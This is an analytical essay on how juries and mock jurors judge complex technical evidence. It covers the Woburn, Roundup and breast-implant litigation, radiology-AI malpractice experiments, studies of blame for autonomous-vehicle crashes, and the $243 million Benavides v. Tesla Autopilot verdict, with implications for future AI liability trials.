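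The Supreme Court has never settled whether a civil case can be too complex for a jury. *Civil Juries and Complex Cases* (Lempert, 1993) found that most federal courts still granted a jury in any suit covered by the constitutional right if one side insisted. A federal suit for damages over an AI system would therefore normally go to a jury if either party wanted one. But after a 1978 trial involving IBM, the jury foreman said that a qualified jury would need to be "a computer technician, a lawyer, an economist".

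### Fifty juries on film

Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues filmed jury deliberations in fifty civil trials in Arizona, which gave them a rare chance to see what real jurors do with experts. Arizona also lets jurors submit written questions for witnesses (lawyers can object first), so the researchers could see what jurors wanted to know while the experts were still testifying.

The jurors asked experts 257 questions, about five per trial. Only 5.8% were about degrees and experience, which suggests that the jurors were not choosing between experts by status. A third were about causation, such as whether an accident had caused an injury, and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions. During deliberations, jurors discussed credentials but also tried to work out whether the experts' testimony was accurate.

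The jurors who understood the evidence best tended to explain it to the others and to have the most influence. This helps a panel with one well-informed member, provided the others can tell who that is. It also makes the outcome depend on who is on the jury, since a jury with no such member has nobody to correct its mistakes.

The films are evidence against the view of Brewer and others that lay people can only rely on experts' reputations. They don't show that the jurors reached the right answers, because jurors can ask intelligent questions and still get the verdict wrong. Most of the fifty cases were also ordinary injury claims, where jurors already have some idea of how cars collide and backs hurt. Jurors asked about a model's hacking ability would have much less knowledge to draw on.

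### Lempert's thirteen complex trials

Lempert rated how defensible the verdicts were in thirteen jury trials that were complex because of their length or subject and that scholars or journalists had examined closely. The trials included antitrust suits, a junk-bond case and an asbestos case. According to Hans's summary, eleven verdicts were highly or moderately defensible and two were not. The ratings are one scholar's judgment, and trials that attract close study may be unusual.

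The chemistry in the trade-secrets trial mystified the jurors, but the result was among the sounder ones because, in Lempert's view, a fair decision did not require a scientist's understanding of it. A jury can often work out who had access to a formula, and what they did with it, without knowing why the formula works. Similarly, jurors deciding whether a developer released a model before finishing a promised test would need the dates and the messages, but very little knowledge of machine learning.

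The weakest verdicts came from the asbestos case and from a pollution case in Woburn, Massachusetts. The Woburn trial is more instructive because the jury got stuck on an unavoidable technical question. Families of eight leukaemia victims sued two companies, W.R. Grace and Beatrice, alleging that industrial solvents from the companies' land had reached two town wells. The wells had supplied the families' homes from 1964 until the state closed them in 1979. The judge, Walter Skinner, split the case into phases, beginning with whether either company had polluted the wells. The jury would hear whether the solvents caused leukaemia only if the families won that phase.

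*Contaminated Verdict* (Pacelle, 1986) reconstructs what happened from interviews with five of the six jurors: a cranberry harvester, a retired nurse, a painting contractor, an insurance clerk and a telephone company supervisor. The sixth was a postal worker. The jury listened for four months, much of that time to experts on groundwater. A Princeton hydrogeologist testified for the families that pollutants would take about three years to travel from Grace's land to the wells. Grace's side estimated roughly 25 years.

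Skinner then gave the jury four written questions about each company:

1. Had chemicals from its land substantially contaminated the wells in the relevant years?
2. When did that contamination begin?
3. Did the company's negligence cause it?
4. When did the contamination caused by negligence begin?

The jurors spent more than a week on the first question. They broke the deadlock after the foreman drew up lists of the evidence for and against each company and asked everyone to argue the opposite side. They found against Grace and cleared Beatrice. On the second question they could not choose between the experts' estimates of travel time, so they wrote "not determined".

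That answer badly damaged the families' case, because in the next phase they could not have shown that anyone drank polluted water before the day the wells closed. Their lawyer had told the jury that the dates mattered but not why, and later admitted to having been "too subtle".

The fourth question was so badly worded that all six jurors misread it. They thought they had to say when Grace had dumped enough solvent to eventually pollute the wells, and chose September 1973, when the factory closed a storm drain that workers had poured solvent into. The jury had therefore formally found both that it could not tell when the solvents reached the wells and that they had arrived by September 1973. Skinner ordered a new trial because of this contradiction, and Grace settled for about $8 million. Defence lawyers had valued the families' original demand at $400 million.

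Pacelle blames the judge and the lawyers. Lempert also points to the verdict form, and Skinner admitted to the jurors that the link between the dates should have been clearer. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Argument Against Polyfurcation of Complex Trials* partly blames splitting the case, which left jurors answering narrow questions without the story that connected them. Michael Keating, who led Grace's defence, thought the case too complicated for a lay jury, and in a later article called the jurors "virtually clueless" about how to decide it.

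Each side has an interest here, including the jurors, who would rather blame the form than themselves. The form's wording clearly caused the contradiction. But one juror realised what "not determined" would do to the families and did not tell the others, and the jury assumed that any dumping after the wells opened was negligent. They hardly discussed whether Grace had taken reasonable care, the question that would matter most in many AI cases.

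It is harder to blame anyone for the jurors' trouble with the travel times. SERC's *Trial Aftermath* (2007), a teaching page hosted by Carleton College, reports a later analysis that ranked Grace's groundwater model as probably the most accurate and Beatrice's as the least, and it describes the verdict as the reverse of that ranking. That description is a little unfair to the jurors, who cleared Beatrice largely because Skinner had told them to consider only what happened after August 1968, and the witnesses placed most of the dumping earlier. Their answer on the travel times, that they could not tell, was honest.

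In the asbestos case, four insulation workers or their widows sued ten manufacturers in Texas. The workers' expert testified that the lung disease asbestosis gets worse over time, and the jury awarded damages on the assumption that all the workers would become as ill as the sickest. Lempert blames the defence, which called nobody to explain that the disease varies. Selvin and Picus (1987), in *Debate Over Jury Performance*, interviewed the jurors and found errors that no defence witness would have prevented. The jurors misapplied evidence, compensated the plaintiffs for expenses the judge had told them to ignore, and added a sum for legal fees. Most had made up their minds before deliberations began.

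### The same science before different juries

In the trials over the weedkiller Roundup, many juries have heard much the same science. The plaintiffs have non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and allege that Monsanto knew its product could cause cancer and failed to warn them. Jurors heard about studies of rodents exposed to the product, studies comparing the histories of people with and without the disease, and analyses that pooled earlier research, some of it sponsored by Monsanto.

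In 2019 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup had caused Edwin Hardeman's lymphoma. The judge had split the trial so that jurors decided causation before hearing most of the evidence about the company's conduct. He thought the scientific question was still open, but he called Monsanto's approach to safety "reprehensible". In 2021 a jury in Los Angeles found that Roundup had not caused a child's lymphoma.

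Different verdicts need not mean that either jury reasoned badly. The plaintiffs had different exposures and illnesses, and each jury decides about one person. The standard of proof also magnifies small differences. If the evidence makes causation about 50% likely, a jury that puts it at 52% finds for the plaintiff and one that puts it at 48% finds for the company. But the chemical either can cause this cancer or it can't, and a series of verdicts does not settle which. AI developers could face the same problem. If one jury accepted a test method and another rejected it, the developers would learn little from the verdicts about how to run the next test.

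### Questions, notes, tutorials and neutral experts

Many of the failures in these trials came from how courts and lawyers presented the case, and courts can change that. Hans reports that letting jurors take notes and ask questions often improves their understanding, although neither made a measurable difference in the Wilmington mock trial. Questions also show the lawyers what the jury has misunderstood while there is still time to correct it. A written question from the Woburn jury about why the dates mattered might have saved the families' case.

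Arizona also lets civil jurors discuss the evidence during the trial, which Hans recommends. A ban on discussion is not much protection against jurors deciding too early, the usual objection to the practice, since the asbestos jurors did that without a rule allowing discussion. Diamond suggests scheduling opposing experts back to back, so that jurors need not compare witnesses they heard weeks apart.

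Tutorials would teach jurors the background before they hear experts disagree about it. Judges in patent cases often receive tutorials, usually organised by the parties. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, made a video for patent juries, and a small study found that it greatly increased viewers' knowledge. Some patent lawyers objected that it favoured the patent office's point of view. Lawyers would argue more over a tutorial on AI testing, because telling jurors at the start what a normal safety test includes could strongly influence the verdict.

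Courts could improve verdict forms at little expense. Hans notes that there has been only modest research on them, and breaking a case into specific questions can backfire, as it did in Woburn. A court could test its draft questions on a few people with no connection to the case. Juries of twelve also represent a community better and find facts better than juries of six, the size used in Woburn.

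Besides lacking diversity, a blue-ribbon jury of graduates may be more biased. In one study of opinions about climate change, people who were more scientifically literate were also more biased in how they read the evidence.

Even with these aids, a jury must still decide which expert is right. A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert to help it do so. According to the National Research Council workshop report, by 2002 the American Association for the Advancement of Science and Duke University both had programmes to help judges find one.

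The best-known example concerns silicone breast implants. In the early 1990s some juries awarded women millions of dollars for diseases they attributed to their implants, before anyone had published a large study of the link. Judge Sam Pointer, who was coordinating thousands of federal claims, appointed four scientists in 1996, one each from immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology. They spent about two years reviewing the research and reported in 1998 that it did not show implants caused the diseases. Lawyers for both sides could question them, and the court recorded their testimony on video for use in later trials.

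The panel gave every court the same reading of the science, which the Roundup juries never had. The women's lawyers still disputed its neutrality because one member had financial dealings with a manufacturer, but Pointer let the report stand. Most of the claims settled, so the episode is weak evidence of how jurors would weigh a neutral expert against hired ones. The four scientists had a body of published research to review, but experts appointed in a dispute over one company's model would need access to the model and would probably have to run the missing tests themselves.

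## Mock jurors faced with an AI system's error rates

Even if neutral experts had run the missing tests and told a jury how often an AI system makes mistakes, the jurors would still have to decide what that error rate means for the person or company on trial. The most direct evidence of how laypeople do this comes from radiology, where doctors already read scans alongside software that flags possible abnormalities.

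In 2025 the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in the medical journal *NEJM AI* with 1,334 American adults. Each participant read about a radiologist who was being sued by a patient or the patient's family for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants then answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). Those who answered no were siding with the patient.

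The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of five versions of the case. In one version, the radiologist worked without AI. In the other four, an AI had checked the same scan and had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and in two of those the participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on a radiology news site, gives the share who sided with the patient:

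| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI and the radiologist both missed the abnormality, participants judged the radiologist much as they did when there was no AI. When the AI caught an abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share siding with the patient rose by 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people fall into a trap of "thinking that AI is magic and gets everything perfect".

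### What the two error rates mean

The 50% figure is a false discovery rate, the share of the AI's alarms that turn out to be false. The 1% figure is a false omission rate, the share of the scans it clears that do contain an abnormality. Suppose a hospital runs the AI on 1,000 patients, 59 of whom have a brain bleed:

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 50 | 50 | 100 |
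| AI clears the scan | 9 | 891 | 900 |

false discovery rate = 50 ÷ 100 = 50%

false omission rate = 9 ÷ 900 = 1%

Participants who heard that half the alarms were false had a good reason to be more lenient, because a careful radiologist would have to dismiss about half of them, whereas dismissing an alarm when nearly all are genuine means ignoring an almost certain bleed. The drop from 72.9% to 48.8% was therefore in the right direction, but it may have been too large. In this hospital, an alarm raises the chance of a bleed from about 6% to 50%, which is a strong reason to look again. A radiologist who missed the bleed despite that warning seems at least as much at fault as one who had no warning. Yet participants sided with the patient slightly less often than when there was no AI, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

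The false omission rate also helped the radiologist. There is a sensible argument for this, because if software that is rarely wrong about a clear scan missed the bleed too, the bleed was probably hard to see. But a 1% false omission rate means less when the condition is rare. If only 1% of patients had a bleed, a program that never flagged anything would have the same rate. In the hospital above, the AI's all-clear is informative because it cuts the chance of a bleed from about 6% to 1%. Jurors need to know how common bleeds are to tell the two situations apart.

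### Reasoning or leniency

One figure makes the software's alarms look unreliable and the other makes its all-clears look reliable, but both made participants more lenient towards the radiologist. Careful reasoning would produce this pattern, because an unreliable alarm is weaker evidence against the radiologist and a reliable all-clear is stronger evidence in the radiologist's favour. Participants would also be more lenient if any mention of error reminded them that mistakes happen. Bernstein and colleagues lean towards this second explanation, suggesting in a passage quoted by AuntMinnie that "priming people with the notion" of imperfection in the AI may make jurors less likely to find that radiologists breached their duty.

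The cancer case gives that explanation some support. The same two error rates moved opinion by 16 and 24 points in the brain case but by only 7 and 6 points in the cancer case. With roughly 130 people in each group, chance alone could produce gaps of 6 or 7 points. People who were working from the numbers should have responded similarly in both cases, unless they had a reason to treat the two diseases differently. The researchers think the perceived severity of the outcomes may have played a part.

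The experiment used only one value for each rate, so it cannot measure sensitivity the way the planted-flaw experiments did. A better test would vary the rates. Participants told that only 5% of the alarms were false should judge the radiologist more harshly than those told 50%. If both groups were equally lenient, the size of the number would have had no effect on their judgment.

The participants also heard no one argue about the figures. In a trial, the radiologist's lawyer would tell the jury that half of the AI's alarms are false. The patient's lawyer could reply that the same software wrongly flags only 50 of the 941 patients without a bleed, or about 5%, and catches 50 of the 59 who have one. Xi and Shroff note that participants received far less detail than real jurors would and had nobody to discuss it with. Discussion might not have helped, since the Wilmington mock jurors got worse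 at one question about percentages after they deliberated.

### Reading the scan twice

The same research group then asked whether jurors would respond to the radiologist's actions as well as the AI's. The follow-up, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used the case of a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. Doctors needed to rule out a brain bleed before giving t-PA, a blood thinner that can make bleeding worse. The AI flagged the scan, the radiologist saw no bleed, and the drug caused irreversible brain damage. Before reading the case, participants learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use.

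In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a news article in the managed-care journal AJMC, reports that 106 of the 142 people given the single-read version sided with the patient (74.7%), compared with 74 of the 140 given the double-read version (52.9%). The second figure is close to the one for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment.

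Mock jurors evidently give a lot of weight to visible diligence, even when it achieves nothing. The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times. Participants were entitled to give credit for the effort, because the legal question was about care, not the result, but they could not know how careful the second reading was. In the invented hacking case, a developer might tell the jury that it ran its exercises twice before release. This might impress the jury even if the developer withheld ordinary hacking tools both times, in which case the second run would prove very little about the model.

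It is also unclear what participants were rewarding, because the two versions differed in more than the number of readings. The abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* allows for this, concluding that the penalty shrinks when a radiologist reads the scan twice, "or at least" gives an opinion before using the AI. Participants may have seen an independent first opinion as a sign of professional judgment. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like "passive deference to the machine", but that description fits poorly because the radiologist had overruled the AI. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researchers did not study the reasons.

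Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that if wrongly disagreeing with an AI hurts radiologists so much in court, they have a motive to agree with it, and patients then undergo unnecessary tests. Staff at an AI company could face the same pressure whenever an automated monitor raises an alert. That might lead them to investigate more alerts, or it might make the company reluctant to record them.

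### Whether specialists would judge differently

Physicians, like laypeople, penalise a doctor for rejecting an AI's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) compared 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so the physicians stood in for the people who would in practice decide such a case.

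All participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. The researchers varied whether the hospital's AI recommended the standard dose or a non-standard one, and whether the doctor accepted the recommendation. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

Among the American participants, the AI's support raised the average rating of the same treatment with the same outcome by 0.42 points. When the doctor gave the standard dose, the average was 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had recommended something else. For the non-standard dose, the averages were 5.16 and 4.74.

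The physicians were more lenient overall than the Americans, by about two-thirds of a point, but the AI's advice influenced them too. Its support raised their rating of the non-standard dose by about three-quarters of a point and of the standard dose by about a quarter of a point, though the difference between those two effects could be due to chance in so small a sample. This evidence suggests that replacing a jury with specialists would not remove deference to AI. The experiment did not vary the AI's accuracy, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have made better use of an error rate.

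### Blaming the car or the driver

Radiologists make the final decision themselves, but autonomous vehicles act on their own, so people have to decide whether the software's mistake is worse than the same mistake by a human. In most experiments, people judge that it is. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports a study with six crash scenarios that were identical except for who or what was driving. Participants blamed the autonomous vehicle more in five of them. In the sixth the pattern reversed sharply, which the researchers link to people's beliefs about what such cars can do.

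*Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) reviews earlier work on how people assign blame for crashes involving self-driving cars. In one experiment, people assigned more responsibility to the manufacturer and the government when a self-driving car was at fault than when a human driver was. In a driving simulator, people whose car was driving itself blamed it for a crash that another car had clearly caused. When a human and a machine share control and both make errors, however, people tend to blame the human more.

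Rachlinski and Wistrich also tested 967 trial judges, most of them American. One group of 531 read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the driver's eyes or the car's sensors. They divided the fault between the taxi and the pedestrian, who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. The other 436 set compensation in a similar case. The judges assigned more of the fault to a self-driving taxi than to a human-driven one, and awarded more money to the person it injured.

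The extra fault assigned to the self-driving car is easier to defend than the extra compensation. A weakness in a sensor may exist in every car in the fleet, so a court might reasonably treat it as more serious than one driver's mistake. But compensation is meant to make up for the injury, and the injuries were identical. These differences appeared even though the judges had read that self-driving and human-driven cars have similar accident rates. Because all of them read this, the experiment cannot show how much it affected their decisions.

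A much larger study in South Korea could show more about how people use evidence of performance. Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, registered an experiment in which 4,200 people would act as judges in six traffic cases each. They later added 2,000 people who read the same cases without legal language. The cases vary in whether the autonomous car avoids accidents better than human drivers or only as well, and whether it carries an infrared camera that could have prevented the crash. The experiment ended on March 31, 2026, but its registry entry, last updated that day, gives no results.

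### When the AI cannot be blamed

A jury that blames an AI system cannot make it pay damages, because the law does not treat it as a person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, examined what happens to that blame. They gave 199 Americans two of four cases each. In one case, an AI deleted a business's data after the manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. Of the participants, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their two cases.

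The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three people had each first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's 15% to the company. Another divided it among the other parties in proportion to their shares, which gave the company 47%. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

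In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), the company did not take on all of the AI's share of the blame. That figure overstates the problem if it is fair to spread the AI's share in proportion. The company took less blame than it would have under proportional sharing in 26 of 95 answers (27%). Judges could reduce the effect by telling jurors who is legally responsible for what the AI did, as they do when an employee causes harm at work.

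Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people would change their findings to get the result they wanted. In some American states, a victim who bears half the fault receives nothing, and elsewhere a defendant with 51% of the fault may have to pay the entire award. Participants learned one such rule, and a calculator showed them what their percentages would mean in money. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not learned such a rule. But one participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the user to think the manuscript would be safe, which was not stated in the case.

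These participants judged a company that had deployed an AI, but they received no figures on how well it worked. Participants in the radiology experiments received figures, but they judged a doctor who had used the software. A 50% false discovery rate is a reason to excuse a radiologist who dismissed an alarm, but it may also be a reason to blame the company that sold the software. The company would also have a strong reason to dispute the figure, which the radiology participants could take as given.

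## The jury that judged Tesla's Autopilot

In the summer of 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to judge Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that Tesla said had played no part in a woman's death.

In a 2019 Tesla Model S, Autopilot combined cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead with automatic steering within a lane. The driver was supposed to watch the road the whole time. On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was using it on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was on the accelerator and the car was going 62 miles per hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 on that road. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. McGee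 accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

McGee settled with the plaintiffs, so Tesla was the only defendant at the trial. Before it began, Judge Beth Bloom threw out the claims that McGee's car had departed from Tesla's intended design and that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what the car could do, according to the law firm WSHB. The jury had to decide whether the design itself was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers. If it found against Tesla, it could also award punitive damages.

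Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and omitting it made the product unreasonably unsafe. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Bloom held that the plaintiffs could win on the first test alone, without identifying a car that would have performed better. This helped the plaintiffs and gave the jurors a question they were unusually well placed to answer, since most of them presumably drove.

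### Hands, roads and the accelerator

The plaintiffs' two main experts were Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, and Mary Cummings, an engineering professor. They criticised three parts of the design.

The first was how Autopilot checked that the driver was paying attention. It sensed whether the driver's hands were turning the steering wheel slightly and gave warnings if they were not. A driver who ignored three warnings got a "strikeout", which switched Autopilot off, but only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, and on average he had Autopilot running again two and a half minutes later. On the night of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

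Moore argued that Tesla should have locked such drivers out for a week. He said that McGee would then have been locked out that night, or the threat would have made him behave. Tesla replied that a one-week lockout would have changed the timing of all later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether a lockout would have covered the day of the crash. Bloom called this persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh. She also left the jury to weigh what Moore called an "empirical study", which consisted of undocumented conversations with unidentified Tesla owners about lockouts, and noted that Tesla had since adopted a week-long suspension. She excluded two of Moore's opinions, on driver training and on the use of unfinished "beta" software, because he had not explained how he reached them.

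The weakness in the argument about strikeouts is that nobody knew how distracted McGee would have been in an ordinary car. He plainly misused Autopilot, but Moore conceded that drivers without it also run that stop sign, and Cummings conceded that McGee might have looked down at his phone anyway. This gap is like a missing control group in a study, the one planted flaw that mock jurors tended to notice, and Tesla's lawyers had every reason to point it out.

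In Tesla (2025), the motion asking Bloom to overturn the verdict, the company stressed that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds, so stricter monitoring of his hands would have changed nothing. But this fact was awkward for Tesla, because a steering sensor cannot detect that a driver with a hand on the wheel is looking at the floor, as McGee was. The experts proposed a camera facing the driver instead. Tesla said that only four cars had one at the time.

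The second criticism was that Autopilot worked on roads it was not meant for. The owner's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could use it on Card Sound Road. The car's satellite navigation could identify the type of road, and the car had applied the lower speed limit for that type. Tesla answered that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and only one, a Cadillac, restricted it by location. The Cadillac's system was hands-free, and Tesla called it a different kind of product. Industry guidance also left it to drivers to decide when to use such features.

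A juror could follow this dispute without engineering knowledge, because Tesla had published a limit and built a car that did not enforce it. Whether other manufacturers were equally lax bears on what was normal in 2019, but less clearly on what a buyer who had read the manual would expect. An AI developer that published a list of forbidden uses and did nothing to block them could face much the same argument.

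The accelerator was the hardest of the three issues. Both sides agreed that Autopilot was still partly engaged as the car approached the junction, because it kept running when the driver pressed the pedal lightly. They disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had switched off Autopilot's speed control and the separate emergency braking system. Tesla said no car in the world would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and that its tests of the best-rated 2019 cars confirmed this. The plaintiffs said the car was still steering itself and should at least have sounded a warning. McGee testified that he had "trusted the technology too much".

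Moore was more cautious than the plaintiffs' case needed. He never said outright that the emergency brakes should have come on, and his report gave likely reasons why they had not, including the angle of the parked Tahoe, the poor light and the car's speed. Bloom held that this did not matter, because failing to brake in such conditions could itself be the defect.

### The file Tesla said it did not have

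The evidence of what the car had detected came from its Autopilot computer. After the crash, the car packed video and sensor readings into a file, sent it to Tesla's servers within minutes and deleted its own copy. For years, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the file. They hired a hacker to copy the memory of the wrecked car's computer, where the data had survived because deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where it is. The recovered data also showed that the upload had succeeded. *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025) reports that Tesla admitted it had made a mistake in not providing the evidence earlier but denied that this was deliberate.

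The plaintiffs used the recovered data to show the jury what the computer had recorded in the last seconds before the crash. It had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it gave no audible alert and never braked. Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025) adds that the data showed Autopilot plotting a path straight through the couple.

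Tesla gave a technical explanation for why the car could appear to have seen two people and driven at them anyway. It said some of the car's software was running in what the company calls "shadow mode", in which it gathers data for features still in development and cannot brake or steer. If so, the recording proves that the car could recognise a Tahoe beside the road, but not that it could safely respond to it. A car that braked for everything it spotted outside its lane would sometimes brake unnecessarily with another car close behind. Tesla said that no evidence contradicted this account.

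The reply is strong under the risk-utility test, which counts false alarms against the alternative design. It is weaker under the consumer-expectations test, because few buyers would expect a car to detect an obstacle and not warn the driver. A similar problem would arise if an AI company's logs showed that an experimental monitor had flagged an attack that the safeguards in use let through. Jurors would need an expert to explain what the monitor could do and how often it was wrong.

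The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account of the missing file only because someone could physically examine the car. A model that runs on its developer's servers leaves no such evidence, so anyone suing over it, as California is suing OpenAI, depends largely on the company to hand over the logs, or on whatever an outside victim recorded. American federal courts can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it and nothing can replace it. Rules about which records a developer must keep, and who else holds a copy, may therefore improve a jury's accuracy more than any change in how it hears experts.

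### Whether the jury was angry

On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the sums Tesla had to pay as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages for them to share. The first two sums are 33% of the losses the jury found, which were $70 million in Angulo's case. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial.

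Tesla's lawyers argued after the trial that it had hardly been about the car. They objected to three kinds of evidence, and Bloom had given reasons for admitting each.

One dispute was over the missing file. Before the trial, Bloom had rejected the plaintiffs' claim that Tesla withheld or destroyed data in bad faith. Their lawyers still spent much of the trial on it and told the jury that Tesla's conduct showed "consciousness of guilt". After the jurors had heard the evidence, Bloom ruled that it had no bearing on punitive damages. But she refused to give them a corrective instruction or declare a mistrial, and she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue in closing that the evidence supported their defect claim.

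Tesla also objected to the jury hearing what its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said about its cars. About three and a half years before the crash, Musk had claimed that radar gave them "superhuman sensors", and in 2016 he said that the car would brake for any dense object in its way, even "an alien spaceship". Bloom barred statements about future fully self-driving cars but allowed those about Autopilot in general, because they would help the jury decide what an ordinary consumer expected. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers kept breaking this rule, and that McGee had never heard any of the statements. The second complaint is only partly relevant, because the test concerns ordinary consumers, not McGee. Tesla's stronger argument was that the plaintiffs had not shown that the statements shaped what consumers believed.

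The last dispute was about evidence of other crashes. WSHB describes Bloom's exclusion of many of them as an important protection for Tesla. But according to Tesla, she later admitted eight that the company had acknowledged knowing about, even though the plaintiffs had not shown that they closely resembled this one. Tesla says she also admitted others from a report by the federal road-safety regulator. She told the jurors to treat the crashes only as evidence of what Tesla knew, and not to infer that a defect had caused them.

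In February 2026, Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. She was reviewing her own rulings, as is normal at that stage, and the appeal is the serious test of them.

The jury put two-thirds of the blame on a man who was not a defendant, which suggests that it was not bent on punishing Tesla. That split also matches experiments in which people blamed the human more when a human and a machine shared control. But the jury valued Angulo's losses at $16 million more than the plaintiffs had asked for. Cummings, a witness in the case, told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a "cover up" of data, though she could only guess at its reasons. Still, the evidence fits a jury that divided the fault with some care and then set the damages in anger. Tesla's complaint about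 the missing file seems the strongest of its three, because the jury heard at length an accusation that the judge had already found unproven.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July 2026 to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Business groups also backed Tesla, arguing that the law should not require carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

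The punitive award looks like the most vulnerable part of the verdict. In 2025, a Florida state court ruled in a case about another fatal Autopilot crash that the plaintiff could not seek punitive damages, because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Bloom thought her case was different because it included evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and that other manufacturers had avoided it. Tesla says the other plaintiff had offered the same kind of evidence. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This argument is weaker, because a company can act recklessly and still be less to blame than a driver who was not looking.

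### Two juries that cleared Tesla

Two California juries had already considered Autopilot in 2023, and both found for Tesla. In April a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street while Autopilot was on. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had made clear the car could not drive itself, and they blamed the driver's inattention. In October a Riverside County jury decided a suit over a crash in which Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree, killing Lee and seriously injuring his two passengers.

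Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says that the Riverside jury "had no trouble" clearing the company, because the driver had been drinking. But the vote was nine to three, the minimum for a civil verdict in California. The Miami case was in federal court, where a jury normally has to be unanimous, so the plaintiffs had to persuade every juror.

The evidence in Riverside was worse for the plaintiffs, since Lee had drunk alcohol and Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on. The Riverside jury also decided a different legal question, whether the car had a manufacturing defect, a claim Bloom dismissed in Miami for lack of evidence. A jury can reject that claim and still think the design is unsafe.

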